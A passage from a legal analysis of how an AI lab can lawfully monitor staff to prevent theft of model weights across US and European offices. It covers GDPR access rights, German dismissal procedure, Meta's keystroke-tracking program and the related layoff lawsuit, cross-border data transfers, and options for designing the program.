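If the lab hires outside investigators, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also matters. It requires an employer to get a person's written permission before obtaining a background report from an outside company. In 1999, Federal Trade Commission staff interpreted this to cover investigations of workplace misconduct, which meant employers would have had to ask suspects for permission to investigate them. Congress changed the law in 2003, so an employer no longer needs permission for an outside investigation of suspected misconduct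 if the report does not concern the person's creditworthiness and goes only to the employer, its agents and certain authorities.

An employer that disciplines or dismisses someone based on such a report must then give that person a summary of the report's nature and substance, but may withhold the names of its sources. The Act does not impose these requirements on an investigation by the lab's own staff.

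### The suspect's right to see the file

Article 15 of the GDPR gives a suspect the same right to a copy of their data as anyone else. The employer normally has one month to respond and can take two more for a complex request. The suspect does not have to give a reason, though the Digital Omnibus could change this rule.

The right of access can extend to work emails. In the Court of Cassation's *Soc. 18 juin 2025, FS-B, n° 23-19.022* (2025), a dismissed director of an advertising group had asked for work emails. The court held that emails an employee sends or receives are the employee's personal data, so the employer must hand over their content and details such as times and recipients, unless this would harm other people's rights. CMS's *Courriels professionnels* complains that employees use such requests to gather evidence for disputes unrelated to data protection.

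A lab can usually withhold the names of colleagues who reported the suspect, its lawyers' advice and the exact rules its detection software uses. It cannot refuse the whole request just because some pages are sensitive. In 2018 a regional labor court in Baden-Württemberg rejected an employer's general claim that it had to protect informants, because the employer had not explained which information would expose whom.

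Germany's *Federal Data Protection Act* lets a company delay telling a suspect about an investigation if telling them would interfere with a legal claim and the company's interest is stronger. But the Act's grounds for refusing an access request do not simply repeat that exception. A lab in Munich that wants to keep an active investigation secret must therefore rely on a narrower rule for information that is secret by its nature, and must record its reasons. Waiting until near the end of the one-month response period and then disclosing everything except the sensitive parts is safer than refusing outright. British law is more helpful to employers because it expressly exempts information whose disclosure would prejudice the detection of crime.

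FGTA-FO's *Veille juridique du 12 au 26 février 2026* (2026) reports that French employers do not have to show an accused employee the file or interview them during an internal investigation, since the employee can contest the evidence later in court. The employer must still hold a formal meeting before dismissing anyone.

### Files on people who turn out to be innocent

Once an employer has cleared someone, it needs much less of the investigation file, but the GDPR sets no date for deleting the rest. In 2006 Europe's data protection authorities advised that companies should normally delete whistleblowing hotline reports within two months of finishing the investigation, unless legal or disciplinary proceedings followed. Under Germany's whistleblower law, employers may keep the records of a report for three years.

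For an alert that came from software, two months is a sensible guide for when to delete copied messages, laptop images and interview notes. The lab may have good reason to keep a short record for longer, with the date, the rule that triggered the alert, the approvals and the outcome, preferably without the person's name. It should also remove the investigation from the person's risk score, because otherwise someone who triggered an alert by covering for a sick colleague could attract more suspicion for years.

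### A researcher in Munich downloads checkpoints

Suppose a researcher in Munich normally opens two or three checkpoints a day. Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved during training. One Thursday evening, the researcher copies 80 of them to a company workstation. The lab's agreement with its works council covers access logs, and staff know about the logs.

The security team can suspend the researcher's access to the weights that night without proof, because doing so protects the files and collects nothing new. If the agreement has an emergency procedure, the team informs the works council on Friday.

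On Friday an analyst reads the existing logs and the project schedule. The researcher might be comparing checkpoints for a paper, and a short question to the project lead could settle it. Suppose no project explains the copying, and the logs show that someone connected an unapproved external drive an hour later. The lab then has facts suggesting that a particular person may have committed a crime under German trade secrets law.

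Before going further, the lab should write down those facts, the measure it plans, and why a milder one would not be enough. It should show the note to the data protection officer and a lawyer, but not to the researcher's colleagues.

The lab's best next step is probably to ask the researcher openly for the laptop and the drive. An examiner would then search the laptop for the 80 files and traces of their transfer, leaving alone anything marked private. If the drive belongs to the researcher, the lab needs consent or a court order to open it. The lab cannot search the researcher's apartment or private cloud account and must leave that to the police.

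Secret monitoring is possible in principle because the lab has a concrete suspicion. It would be defensible only if the open search was likely to fail, for example because the lab had reason to think an accomplice would destroy the copies. The works council's rights also apply to the monitoring tool. Now that the lab has cut off access, a keylogger would reveal little about Thursday's copying, so a court could easily find it unnecessary.

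German law allows an employer to dismiss someone on strong suspicion alone, but only after giving the person a chance to respond. The lab should normally interview the researcher within a week of learning the main facts. It has to describe the suspected copying specifically enough for the researcher to answer, and should let the researcher bring a lawyer.

If the answers are not convincing, the lab must inform the works council of its reasons and consider the council's response before it sends the dismissal letter. The council has three days to respond to an immediate dismissal and a week for one with notice. It can object to either kind of dismissal but cannot veto it. An immediate dismissal must reach the researcher within two weeks of the day the person entitled to dismiss learns the decisive facts. If that person learns the last of those facts from an interview on day 8, the deadline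 is day 22. The researcher then has three weeks to sue.

Several shortcuts could cost the lab its case.

| Shortcut | Likely effect on the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Putting keyloggers on the whole team's laptops on Thursday night | A court excludes what they record, though the access logs remain usable |
| Dismissing on suspicion without an interview | Suspicion no longer suffices, so the lab must prove the theft |
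| Sending the letter before hearing the works council | The dismissal is void, however strong the evidence |
| Waiting a month for headquarters to approve the decision | Immediate dismissal is no longer possible, but dismissal with notice may be |
| Using logs in a way the works agreement prohibits | A court can probably still consider them, but the council can seek an injunction |

Keyloggers are the most tempting shortcut because they seem to add evidence without any downside. Skipping the works council is worse, because no evidence the lab finds later can make the dismissal letter valid.

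The researcher might also have a good explanation, for example that the drive held a backup an administrator had approved by phone but forgotten to record. In that case, the lab should restore access and delete the file on the schedule above. If the lab used existing data for a new purpose and postponed telling the researcher, the *Federal Data Protection Act* requires it to tell them no later than two weeks after the reason for secrecy ends.

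## Running one program across several countries

A monitoring tool on one employee's laptop also collects data about the people who write to that employee, some of whom may work under another country's law. The best-documented case at an AI company is Meta's Model Capability Initiative (MCI), which recorded keystrokes, screen images and messages. Meta built MCI to train AI models rather than to detect theft, but a security team that collected the same data across borders would face many of the same legal problems.

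### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta told staff that it was installing tracking software on US employees' work computers. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the software would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on a list of work apps and websites, and take some screenshots. Meta wanted its AI agents to learn ordinary tasks, such as using dropdown menus, from examples of people doing them. It said that safeguards protected sensitive content and that it would not use the data for anything else.

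Meta employees could not refuse the monitoring. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, telling one of them that "there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." The tool could also record Gmail, so Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email at work. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews. That same week, it confirmed plans to lay off about 10% of its workforce.

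US law gave employees few ways to stop this. California's privacy rules probably required a written risk assessment before launch. Bosworth told staff that the project had completed "the usual kind" of privacy review, but it is unclear whether that review met the state's rules.

Meta did not install the tool on European employees' computers. Tech Policy Press asked a European Commission spokesperson whether EU law could deal with such a program. The spokesperson pointed to the GDPR's limits on training AI with personal data and to the AI Act's workplace rules (Carolan, 2026, *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*). The spokesperson was describing the law and did not find that Meta had broken it.

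In May, flyers appeared in several US offices calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asking staff to sign a petition. The flyers cited the National Labor Relations Act, according to The Next Web (2026). The Act very likely protects such a petition.

On May 29, Reuters reported that Meta's monitoring tool also captured messages from people outside the United States. It cited a question-and-answer document in which Meta told staff that if a US colleague emailed or chatted with someone abroad while the tool was on, "that activity would be captured." The tool collected data from more than 200 apps and websites.

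Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Vienna-based privacy group noyb, argued that this could break the GDPR's rule on purpose limitation. In her view, if an employee in Dublin writes a message for work, feeding it into an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. Meta replied that it had installed the tool only on US devices, that it had notified non-US employees, and that the tool focused on how people use computers rather than on what their screens show.

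Meta also told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that neither EU employees' data nor screen recordings fell within the tool's "primary purpose". But if the GDPR applies, it also covers personal data that a company collects as a side effect.

Meta promised to separate the data from employees' identities and told staff that it would therefore be unable to look up or delete one person's data. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but removing the sender's name does not make a message anonymous if the text describes the sender's illness or project.

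A Meta employee analyzed the tool's log files and concluded that the company had attached it to existing data security software, which gave it access to code changes, web addresses and copied text. Paul and Sterling report that other employees replicated the analysis. A Meta spokesperson called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but did not address the specific claims. If the conclusions were correct, Meta used access it had obtained for security to gather training data, which is the kind of reuse that purpose limitation restricts.

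By early June, more than 1,500 people had signed the petition. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Meta then let employees pause the tool for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. The pause gave US employees some control over their own laptops, but it did not help a colleague in Dublin, who could not use it.

Later that month, a Meta engineer found that people across the company could open data the tool had collected. The data included private conversations and performance information, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). Meta suspended the program while it investigated, and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

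This incident is a warning for security teams in particular, because a store of every employee's keystrokes and screen captures may contain passwords, unreleased research and private messages. A thief inside the company could find it more useful than any single laptop.

Meta had not restarted the program by mid-September. It described MCI as suspended rather than canceled and indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

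### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

Twenty-six current and former employees sued Meta in federal court in San Francisco on July 13, 2026, over its layoffs of about 8,000 people. They allege that Meta used AI tools to score and rank staff, and that the tools penalized people who had taken protected leave or had disabilities. About half had taken leave for caregiving or pregnancy-related reasons, according to Fortune (2026).

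The complaint alleges that Meta drew on keystroke and activity data when choosing whom to lay off, and that Meta had deployed a monitoring program across its workforce before announcing it internally as MCI, according to HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. Meta denies the allegations and says that people, not AI, made the decisions.

The Family and Medical Leave Act bars employers from counting protected leave against an employee, as Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* explains. Civil rights law can also prohibit a measure that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the employer has a good enough reason for using it. Someone on maternity leave types nothing and uses no AI tools, so a productivity score that doesn't adjust for leave will rank that person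 near the bottom.

An insider-risk score could have a similar flaw if it compares an employee's activity this week with the last few months. An engineer who returns from four months of leave and opens hundreds of files to catch up would score as very unusual.

Judge William Orrick refused on July 17 to temporarily block the layoffs. According to Wiessner's *Analysis-Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*, he wrote that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened" and accepted Meta's account because they had no evidence to rebut it. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that he did order Meta to explain how it had selected four plaintiffs whose visas it sponsored.

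The plaintiffs had signed agreements to resolve disputes through individual, confidential arbitration. In August, Meta argued that they could seek every form of relief there (MLex, *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees*, 2026). On August 24, Orrick said they were unlikely to win a longer-lasting order and that their claims probably belonged in arbitration (Miller, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, 2026). No court is known to have found that Meta used monitoring data to choose whom to lay off. Because arbitration is confidential, the public may never learn what the arbitrators decide.

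A lab that promises to keep security data away from managers should be able to prove that it did. The simplest proof is a log of who searched the data and why.

### What the Irish regulator has done

The DPC had not opened a formal investigation into MCI by June 1, according to The Next Web's *Meta's employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026). It is not known to have opened one since.

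The regulator has since objected to a closely related practice. On December 4, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) described talks with several global technology companies about AI agents that users connect to their email and messages. Some of the companies had planned to train models on what the agents found there. The DPC said that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR" and that the companies had committed not to do it.

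The statement names no company and does not discuss employees, so it is not a ruling on MCI. But its reasoning would help a Meta employee in Dublin, because the DPC was also concerned about people who write to someone using an agent without knowing that the agent will process their words. Meta could answer that it told its non-US staff about the tool, and that messages between colleagues on company systems are less private than messages between friends. The first answer is weaker for customers and suppliers, whom Meta may not have told.

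### When the GDPR covers a tool in California

Article 3 of the GDPR can bring a US company's monitoring under European law in two ways.

The first, based on the activities of an EU office, covers the seven-office lab's logs of its Dublin engineers wherever it keeps them.

The GDPR also covers companies without an EU office if they monitor the behavior of people in the EU or offer them goods or services. Coverage depends on where the person is, not on citizenship. A US company with one remote engineer in Lisbon therefore cannot avoid the GDPR by having no office there.

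Messages captured from a US colleague's screen are harder to classify. A company could argue that it was monitoring someone in San Francisco and picked up a message from Dublin by chance. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, gives this argument some support. Under that guidance, not every collection of data about people in the EU counts as monitoring them. The argument is weaker for a company that knows its staff in both places talk to each other all day, as Meta's question-and-answer document suggests Meta did.

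The company's Irish subsidiary also has obligations under the GDPR. Because it shares messages with its US parent, it has to consider what the parent will do with them. A lab can't treat a Dublin employee's side of a conversation as subject only to US law just because someone took the screenshot on a laptop in San Francisco.

A security team has a better case for using employees' messages than an AI training team, because protecting a company's systems is closer to the reason people have work accounts. The security team still has to tell the Dublin staff about the monitoring and show that it needs their messages. The lab should either apply its European rules to every Slack channel with a European member or have the monitoring tool skip those channels.

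### The Scale AI complaints

On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, a San Francisco company whose Outlier platform pays freelancers to write prompts and rate chatbots' answers. According to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026), noyb alleges that Outlier tracked people at work with advertising and analytics tools, repeatedly made them verify their identity with biometric checks, and did not answer requests for their data. Scale AI says the claims are unfounded and that it discloses its practices and obtains contributors' consent. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

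The case matters for labs partly because the GDPR protects freelancers as well as employees. Scale AI's reliance on consent could also be a problem, for the same reason as with employees.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company operating in several EU countries normally deals with a single lead regulator, in the country of its main EU office. The complaints state that Scale AI has no such office, so noyb filed them where the workers live: one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, and two in Austria. Scale AI may therefore have to defend the same practices before four authorities, which could reach different conclusions or each impose a fine.

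A lab with a regional headquarters in Dublin may still have to answer to several data protection regulators. In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that an EU headquarters counts as the main office only if it makes the decisions about how and why the company processes the data, and has the power to carry them out. If the security team in San Francisco chooses the tools, search terms and retention periods, the lab may have no lead regulator for its insider-risk program, and the Irish, French and Bavarian authorities could each investigate it.

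To use the one-stop shop, the lab would have to give its Dublin company real authority over monitoring in the EU, including the power to say no. This would make a uniform worldwide program harder to run, but it would also give the lab someone in Europe who can explain its choices to a regulator.

### Sending alerts to a US security team

Suppose an engineer at the lab's German subsidiary in Munich triggers an alert, and an analyst at the US parent in San Francisco opens it. The GDPR treats the subsidiary and the parent as separate companies, so showing the analyst the alert is an international transfer.

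Under EDPB guidance, making data available to a company outside the EU counts as a transfer, even if the data is stored in Europe and the company's staff only view it remotely. In May 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because TikTok had let staff in China access European users' data remotely without showing that the data had adequate protection. TikTok said it would appeal. A lab that stores its European logs in Frankfurt therefore still has to comply with the transfer rules if its analysts in California can open them.

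The EDPB does not consider it a transfer when an analyst employed by the Irish subsidiary opens the same log on a trip to San Francisco, because no second company receives the data. The subsidiary must still keep the data secure.

The lab has two main ways to make regular transfers lawful.

- The EU-US Data Privacy Framework covers US companies that certify that they follow its principles. The certification must specifically include employee data, and the company must agree to cooperate with European authorities over that data.
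- Standard contractual clauses are contract terms that the European Commission has approved. The subsidiary and the parent sign them, state the purposes of the transfer, and assess whether US law would prevent the parent from keeping its promises.

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework involves less work for each transfer but is legally less secure. The EU Court of Justice struck down its two predecessors in 2015 and 2020, largely because of US government surveillance. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the current framework, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. The court considered only the facts as they stood in July 2023, when the Commission adopted the framework, so it did not decide whether later changes in the US government had weakened it. Latombe appealed the following month, and no ruling on the appeal is known.

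A cautious lab would both certify under the framework and sign the clauses, so that its analysts can keep their access to the data if the court strikes the framework down. A company with neither can face a large fine. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to its US headquarters for more than two years without a valid transfer mechanism. Uber said it would appeal.

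The clauses extend purpose limitation to the US parent, which generally may use the data only for the purposes written into them. If the stated purpose is "detecting theft of model weights", the parent cannot pass the same logs to a team training AI agents.

A valid transfer mechanism does not make the monitoring itself lawful. The lab still has to show that it needs the data, and it has to reach an agreement with the Munich works council.

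The United Kingdom and Switzerland have similar contract terms and their own arrangements with the United States that build on the EU framework. The EU also recognizes both countries' data protection laws as adequate, so the Munich subsidiary could send an alert to an analyst in London without either mechanism. A small team in Dublin or London could handle the first review of all European alerts. It could then send San Francisco a coded account number and a description of the files, and reveal the engineer's name only if the case became serious. This reduces the number of transfers the lab has to justify, although the coded data is still personal data if the US team can find out whose it is.

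### When a US court wants European logs

An investigation can lead to a lawsuit in the United States. For example, the lab might sue a former San Francisco engineer for stealing secrets, and the engineer might demand the access logs of colleagues in Munich and Paris to show that someone else copied the files.

A US court can order a company to produce documents it controls, even if they are abroad. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that litigants do not have to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty for obtaining evidence in other countries. When deciding whether to order production, the judge weighs factors including how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how strongly the foreign country objects.

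Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement. The GDPR lets a company send data abroad when necessary for a legal claim, but the European Data Protection Board reads that exception narrowly and expects such transfers to be occasional.

France and Switzerland add criminal penalties for some ways of collecting or sharing evidence for foreign proceedings. A French statute prohibits people from giving commercial or technical information to foreign courts outside treaty channels, and Swiss law restricts gathering evidence in Switzerland for a foreign proceeding without permission. US judges have often ordered companies to produce documents despite the French statute, partly because prosecutions under it have been rare.

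The lab can usually satisfy both sides if it starts early. It should offer only the logs for the disputed files and dates, replace names with codes, and ask the judge for a confidentiality order. If the judge insists on names from Paris, the lab can ask to use the treaty procedure for those names only. Short retention periods also help, because a lab cannot be forced to produce logs it properly deleted before it had reason to expect a lawsuit.

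### Three ways to design the program

The lab could apply the strictest country's rules everywhere, run separate programs in each region, or use one common core with local additions.

**Applying the strictest rules everywhere** would require the lab to give up continuous keystroke and screen capture at all seven offices, because Zurich bars it, and to forbid managers to use security data to judge performance. A single policy is easy to explain and audit, and an engineer who moves from New York to Munich keeps the same protections. It also avoids Meta's problem, since a US laptop would collect nothing about a Dublin colleague that the lab could not collect in Dublin.

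Following the strictest European rules in every office would reduce paperwork less than the lab might hope, because New York and California require different notices and an agreement in Munich does not replace consultation in Paris. The bigger drawback is weaker security, since the lab would lose monitoring tools that are lawful in the United States, where many of the people with access to its secrets may work. If the lab waited for approval in Munich before starting anywhere, the delay could leave every office exposed for months. A cleared US facility might also have to do more monitoring than the strictest European rule allows.

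A company could run separate regional programs, with fuller monitoring for US staff and a lighter version for Europe. Meta did this with MCI, and Platformer remarked that employees could technically opt out by moving to Europe.

This gives the security team the most data in the short term, but a thief can exploit the difference in monitoring between regions. If an engineer in Munich can open the same weights as one in San Francisco, heavier monitoring in San Francisco does little to protect the weights. The lab could compensate by giving European staff less access, though that would hinder their research somewhat. It would also need two sets of tools and two teams, and an analyst might miss a theft that involved one person in each region. Messages between the regions would still need special treatment, as they did at Meta.

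Every office would have the same controls on the model weights: few people with access, a log of each time someone opens a file, alerts when files leave, and blocks on copying to unmanaged devices. Each office could then add what its local law allows. The San Francisco and New York offices might scan internal channels where every member has consented. The London office might capture only windows that display documents on a short list of secret ones.

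Security guidance for AI labs supports putting these controls first. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, includes among its main recommendations keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. It also recommends insider threat programs, so it does not suggest that access controls are enough by themselves. The EU's Code of Practice also emphasizes control over where the weights are and who has access.

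The common core also has drawbacks. Someone has to track where each employee works and change that person's settings on the day they move. Shared channels must follow the stricter rule. The lab still needs agreement in Munich and consultation in Paris, so it should begin those talks first.

| Design | Cost in security | Cost in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rules everywhere | Loses lawful tools in the US, and may delay all offices | Lowest, though each office still needs its own notices and consultations |
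| Separate regional programs | Leaves a weaker office for a thief to exploit, and splits the evidence | High, with two systems and constant problems over shared messages |
| Common core with local additions | Catches fewer leaks of secrets that people can memorize or retype | Moderate, with local settings to maintain |

For model weights, the common core is the best of the three. It protects the files equally at every office and relies on the data that all seven legal systems accept most readily. The case for it is weaker for secrets that people can memorize, because access logs do little to protect them. A lab that considers such secrets as valuable as its weights will want more local additions and should expect to defend each one.

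### The seven streams at seven offices

The table shows how the rules apply to routine, announced monitoring of staff who handle secrets. It assumes that the Munich office has a works council and that the Paris office is large enough that the company must consult one there. The alerts cover file names and destinations, and the row on keystrokes and screens assumes the company captures everything continuously. Secret monitoring of one suspect follows different rules.

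"Notice" means the monitoring is generally lawful if the lab has properly told staff about it and, in Europe, has also documented a legal basis. "Conditions" means the lab must do more than that, and "Barred" means a court or regulator would probably reject the monitoring. These are general judgments, and a badly designed system can be unlawful in any country.

| Data stream | San Francisco | New York | London | Dublin | Paris | Munich | Zurich |
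|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs for weights and code | Notice: state privacy law allows proportionate security logs | Notice: few limits on technical logs | Notice: narrow logs pass the balancing test | Notice: narrow logs pass the balancing test | Conditions: works council consultation | Conditions: works council agreement | Notice: security purpose, if limited to sensitive files |
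| Alerts on files leaving devices | Notice: no message content involved | Notice: written warning covers internet use | Conditions: impact assessment | Conditions: impact assessment | Conditions: consultation and impact assessment | Conditions: agreement and impact assessment | Notice: security purpose, if narrow |
| Message metadata | Notice: usually no risk assessment | Notice: written warning covers email | Conditions: proof of need and short retention | Conditions: proof of need and short retention | Conditions: consultation and short retention | Conditions: agreement and short retention | Conditions: security use only |
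| Message content | Conditions: all-party consent for live scans, and a risk assessment | Notice: a signed policy also supplies consent | Conditions: warning to users and a narrow scan | Conditions: proof that milder methods fail | Conditions: consultation, and no opening of items marked private | Conditions: agreement and proof of need | Conditions: narrow security scans only |
| Keystrokes and screen images | Conditions: risk assessment and a strong reason | Notice: no general state ban, but wiretap law still applies | Barred: disproportionate | Barred: fails the necessity test | Barred: the regulator has fined similar capture | Barred: keyloggers need a concrete suspicion | Barred: counts as monitoring behavior |
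| Badge and biometric data | Conditions: risk assessment for fingerprints | Conditions: fingerprints must be voluntary | Conditions: proof that a badge and PIN are not enough | Conditions: special exception for biometric data | Conditions: consultation and the biometric exception | Conditions: agreement and the biometric exception | Conditions: necessary for a secure area |
| Risk scores built from the rest | Conditions: risk assessment, and human corroboration from July 2027 | Notice: discrimination and labor law still apply | Conditions: impact assessment and a right to human review | Conditions: impact assessment and no dismissal by software alone | Conditions: the Dublin rules plus consultation | Conditions: the Dublin rules plus agreement | Conditions: built only from narrow security logs |
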